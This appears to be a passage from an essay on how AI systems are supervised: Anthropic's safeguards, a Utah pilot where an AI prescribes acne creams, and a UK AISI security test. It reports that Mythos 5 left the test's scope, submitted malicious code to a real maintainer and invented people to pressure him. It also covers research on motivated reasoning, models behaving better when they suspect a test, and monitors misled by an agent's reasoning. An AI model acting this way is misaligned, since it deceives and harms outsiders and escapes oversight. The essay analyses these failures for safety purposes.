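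Some of his critics partly agree with him on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the superintelligence it is racing to build, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. They disagree mainly about whether that will stay true. A filter has to detect what it is meant to block, which gets harder as the model becomes capable of things the filter's designers don't fully understand.

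For security, the filter may be a good enough substitute for a while, because each repaired flaw leaves it with less to protect. Judging by the ledger, those repairs are happening slowly. For biology, the filter may have to hold indefinitely against people who need to get past it only once.

Anthropic also decides when the pause ends. Amodei described the missing standard as the one that "we believe more capable models require", so the company will judge for itself whether it has met the standard for a model it wants to sell. He calls even a six-week delay in training very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, less than two weeks after it went public, so investors were not yet punishing it for caution. If a rival releases a stronger model while Anthropic's classifiers still fall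 short, Anthropic will have much the same reason to lower its standard as Tesla had.

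## Supervising the AI itself: a prescribing pilot and a security test

Anthropic's vetting and filters do little when an honest user gives an AI a reasonable task and the AI does something harmful while doing it. In that case, a human has to supervise the AI as an instructor supervises a pupil.

Doctors in Utah now supervise an AI that prescribes acne treatments. In July 2026, British security experts were responsible for Claude Mythos 5 during a test, and the model attacked people who had no part in the test.

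### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
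- From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

The first stage is a lot like dual control. The physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, just as an instructor could push the stick forward before the wing stalled. The physician has an advantage over the instructor, because no prescription goes out until the physician approves it, while a Camel kept flying as its instructor decided what to do.

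The short list is a capability limit that makes the physician's job easier by ruling out the worst choices. A wrong cream may irritate the skin or do nothing, and the patient can stop using it. Isotretinoin, the strongest acne drug, can cause severe birth defects, but patients normally take it as a capsule, so a list of topical treatments excludes it. The list doesn't help if the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne. A physician might notice the mistake if the AI has collected good enough information.

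Once physicians review prescriptions only after they are issued, they can limit the damage from a mistake but not prevent it. That may be enough for acne, because a doctor who reads the file a few days later can still change the treatment. It would not be enough for a drug that can do lasting harm in a single dose.

When physicians check only a sample of prescriptions, they miss some mistakes. Suppose they check one in twenty (an invented figure) and the AI always gives the wrong treatment to patients with a certain condition. On average, 19 of those patients would get the wrong treatment before a physician checked a prescription for this condition.

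The early stages are also too short to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made no serious mistakes with its first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, that limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent. A mistake that affected one patient in a thousand would probably not occur among the first 500.

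### Who decides when to relax supervision

Nolla has a commercial reason to want the approvals to end. Its prices start at $4.99 a month, which can't pay for much of a physician's time. But unlike Tesla, which dropped its driving score on its own, Nolla can't drop the approvals by itself.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts twelve months from the day Nolla opens the service, unless the parties extend it. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and any change needs the written consent of every party, including the state's licensing division. The state says the agreement is not an endorsement of Nolla's AI. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in such pilots can propose their own safety benchmarks, but the state has to approve them.

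It is less clear what would stop the pilot early. The three stages depend on the number of patients, which doesn't measure how well the AI has treated them. A useful stopping rule would set, for example, how many rejections among the first 100 prescriptions would require a physician to keep approving every one. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI is already prescribing for some patients, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

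Utah had an earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that the AI automatically referred some cases to a physician and that patients could ask for a human review. A working group from the medical board now comments on new proposals before the state accepts them.

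The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* puts that pilot in its first phase, in which a clinician authorises every request. It rates the incidents so far as minor to moderate at worst. That record is reassuring about the AI and clinician together, but it can't show how the AI would perform without the clinician.

### An attack during a security test

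The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much damage malicious users could do with new models. In July 2026 it ran a challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' security filters to measure everything the models could do.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

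Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would do this from a fresh start.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and for up to three days the main protection was the judgement of a maintainer who didn't know the test existed. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, and the alert came from general security monitoring.

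### What the experts could not change

AISI's case suggests that expert users are not enough to make an AI safe. Its staff test dangerous models for a living, and they wanted to learn about attacks, not to carry them out.

AISI says its own choices partly enabled what happened. In some runs, it set up the task wrongly, so the task appeared to the agent to have no permitted solution. Better handling would also have kept the agents off the open internet. But Mythos 5 went outside the test even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

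*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the model. An agent working on a long task eventually runs out of room for its full record, so it continues from a summary of its work. The AISI researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue from the edited version. Another AI system simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

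The researchers inserted into the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25.

A direct order therefore worked much better than the facts did, but it would still be a poor safety measure. The 12 per cent failure rate comes from only 25 replays, so the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. An order from the user might have more effect than one in the agent's own summary, but the user would have to think of what to forbid. AISI had not told its agents to leave strangers alone, because earlier experience suggested that models with alignment training didn't need to be told.

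Mythos 5's answers to direct questions make its attack harder to explain as a misunderstanding. After about four of the 16 edits, it would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it went back to the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison often did the same, although the result depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

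When Mythos 5 did claim that the maintainer was fictional, its arguments were often bad. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted it, though many real programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fictional, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training and their evidence is indirect.

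A Camel pupil could also know the right answer on the ground and do the wrong thing in the air, but he was trying to fly safely, and after enough practice he did. In the attack, Mythos 5 carried out a long and fairly skilful plan that it should have rejected at the start, rather than making a clumsy attempt to do what AISI wanted. More skilful handling by the user could not have turned the attack into safe behaviour.

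### Are newer models better?

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. All had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
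| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models seem to have improved greatly. Mythos 5 attacked in about 300 of its 500 runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, attacked in one of 300. OpenAI's models got worse, with GPT-5.5 never attacking and GPT-6 Astra attacking in 32 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm, so its perfect score may reflect inability more than good judgement. Opus 4.8 also looks better than it should, because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when it ran out of room.

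While working on the task, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs. Later Anthropic models did so much more often, which complicates the results. Models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack, but a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently on a real job.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence from its September review of four incidents in which its models had reached real systems during other security tests. It found that the tendency to reason towards a convenient conclusion had been declining in its newer models, and that Mythos 5 was an outlier. AISI's position is more cautious and, for now, better supported.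 Järviniemi and colleagues don't deny that training helped, but they can't separate its effect from that of test awareness.

Looking only at runs in which a newer model never mentioned a test would help, but it would not be conclusive, because a model might suspect a test without writing it down. The test could also overstate a model's willingness to attack. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might be less willing to attack a target it thought was real.

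### The objection that nobody uses AI this way

AISI's test was unlike most people's use of AI. The institute says that it saw a small number of events in very specific conditions, and that nobody can buy the models in the configuration it tested. In its first public response, Anthropic treated the incident largely as a testing problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's call for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" such agents. Anthropic had also said that its normal guardrails would have blocked its own separate incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

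For users of Claude Fable, this is a good answer, because an agent that began to write malicious code would probably trigger the filter.

The answer is weaker for the organisations that have Mythos, because Mythos 5 came without Fable's classifiers, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out. These organisations want the model for security work, which is also what AISI was doing. An approved user who gives Mythos a hard security task and an internet connection may therefore be working in conditions closer to AISI's than to those of a Fable user. Vetting can establish that such a user is honest and competent, but AISI was both, and Mythos still targeted real developers during its test.

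Other features of the test are ordinary. Agents often need the internet, work for hours from summaries of their earlier work, and get stuck on tasks that are harder than the user expected. All these experiments involved security challenges, so it remains unknown whether Mythos 5 would ignore other people's interests to finish, say, a piece of accounting. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) gives a good reason to find out: people increasingly leave agents to do long tasks without supervision. A security filter wouldn't help with misconduct in accounting, since it only detects hacking.

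The objection is right that AISI's figures can't predict how often this will happen in everyday use, but it does not show that the tendency comes from the test conditions. Switching off the filters let the agents act on a tendency that the filters would have hidden.

### Models that only staff can use

A company could respond by letting only its own experts use its most dangerous models, which would be the strictest form of restricted release.

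Mills (2026) reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that some had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

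OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, Anthropic announced its pause in new public releases.

Two dozen people are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and the most worried employees may have been the most willing to talk to a reporter. The two dozen also gave no test results that outsiders could check. But their claim that strong models are hard to control fits what AISI published a month earlier, and they have seen models that AISI's report doesn't cover.

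Anthropic is right that internal use is not safe in itself. It keeps the model away from criminals, provided nobody steals it, but it doesn't stop the model from making bad choices, and an agent inside an AI company may have access to valuable code and computers. In its incident report, AISI warns of this danger from capable agents that exceed their authority in research settings or when privileged users run them.

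Internal use also leaves fewer people who might notice an agent's misbehavior. In July an outside maintainer refused the malicious code, and GitHub, which hosts the project, helped clean up. AISI published an account that embarrassed both itself and the model's developer. If an internal agent damages only the company's own systems, the company can decide by itself whether to tell anyone else.

### Applying the five tests

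Utah's patients chose to use Nolla's service, and the state has partly protected them by barring Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The maintainer in AISI's case had not accepted any risk, and neither had the people who would have run the malicious code if it had got through.

While a physician has to approve Nolla's prescriptions, the physician's skill can make them safe, but it doesn't make the AI more skilful. A Camel pupil carried what he learned from every lesson into his first solo, whereas an AI model doesn't normally learn from one job to the next unless its developer retrains it on the corrections. If Nolla doesn't do that, the AI will be no better at prescribing for its 101st patient than for its first, even though the physician will have stepped back by then.

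A physician who approves each prescription can always step in on time. AISI has been building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, which would bring its tests closer to that standard. But Nolla's physicians can compare a prescription with the patient's symptoms, whereas a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by the same bad arguments as the agent. Anthropic concluded that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents for this reason. Physicians can also become inattentive, as Tesla's drivers can, and someone who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may not look closely at the next.

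Limiting the AI to a short list of drugs should work well if the software enforces the limit, because the AI has little reason to work around it and the patient can't easily do so. AISI's limits also held, in that no agent tried to break out of the sealed environment that separated it from the institute's other systems. But AISI had left an internet connection open on purpose, and the agents used it to reach strangers. Closing it would probably have protected the maintainer however badly the model reasoned. The drawback is that an agent without internet access is less useful, and a test without it measures less of what an attacker could do.

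Utah doesn't strictly need a fix. A physician could keep approving every acne prescription for years if patients or the state paid for it, which would be no more dangerous than an ordinary clinic with a fast assistant. For agents like Mythos 5, the same supervision would require a person to approve each of a task's hundreds of steps, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Anthropic may already have found a fix in the training of its later models. Until someone can show that those models behave as well when they don't identify a situation as a possible test, users would be wise to restrict what the models can access.
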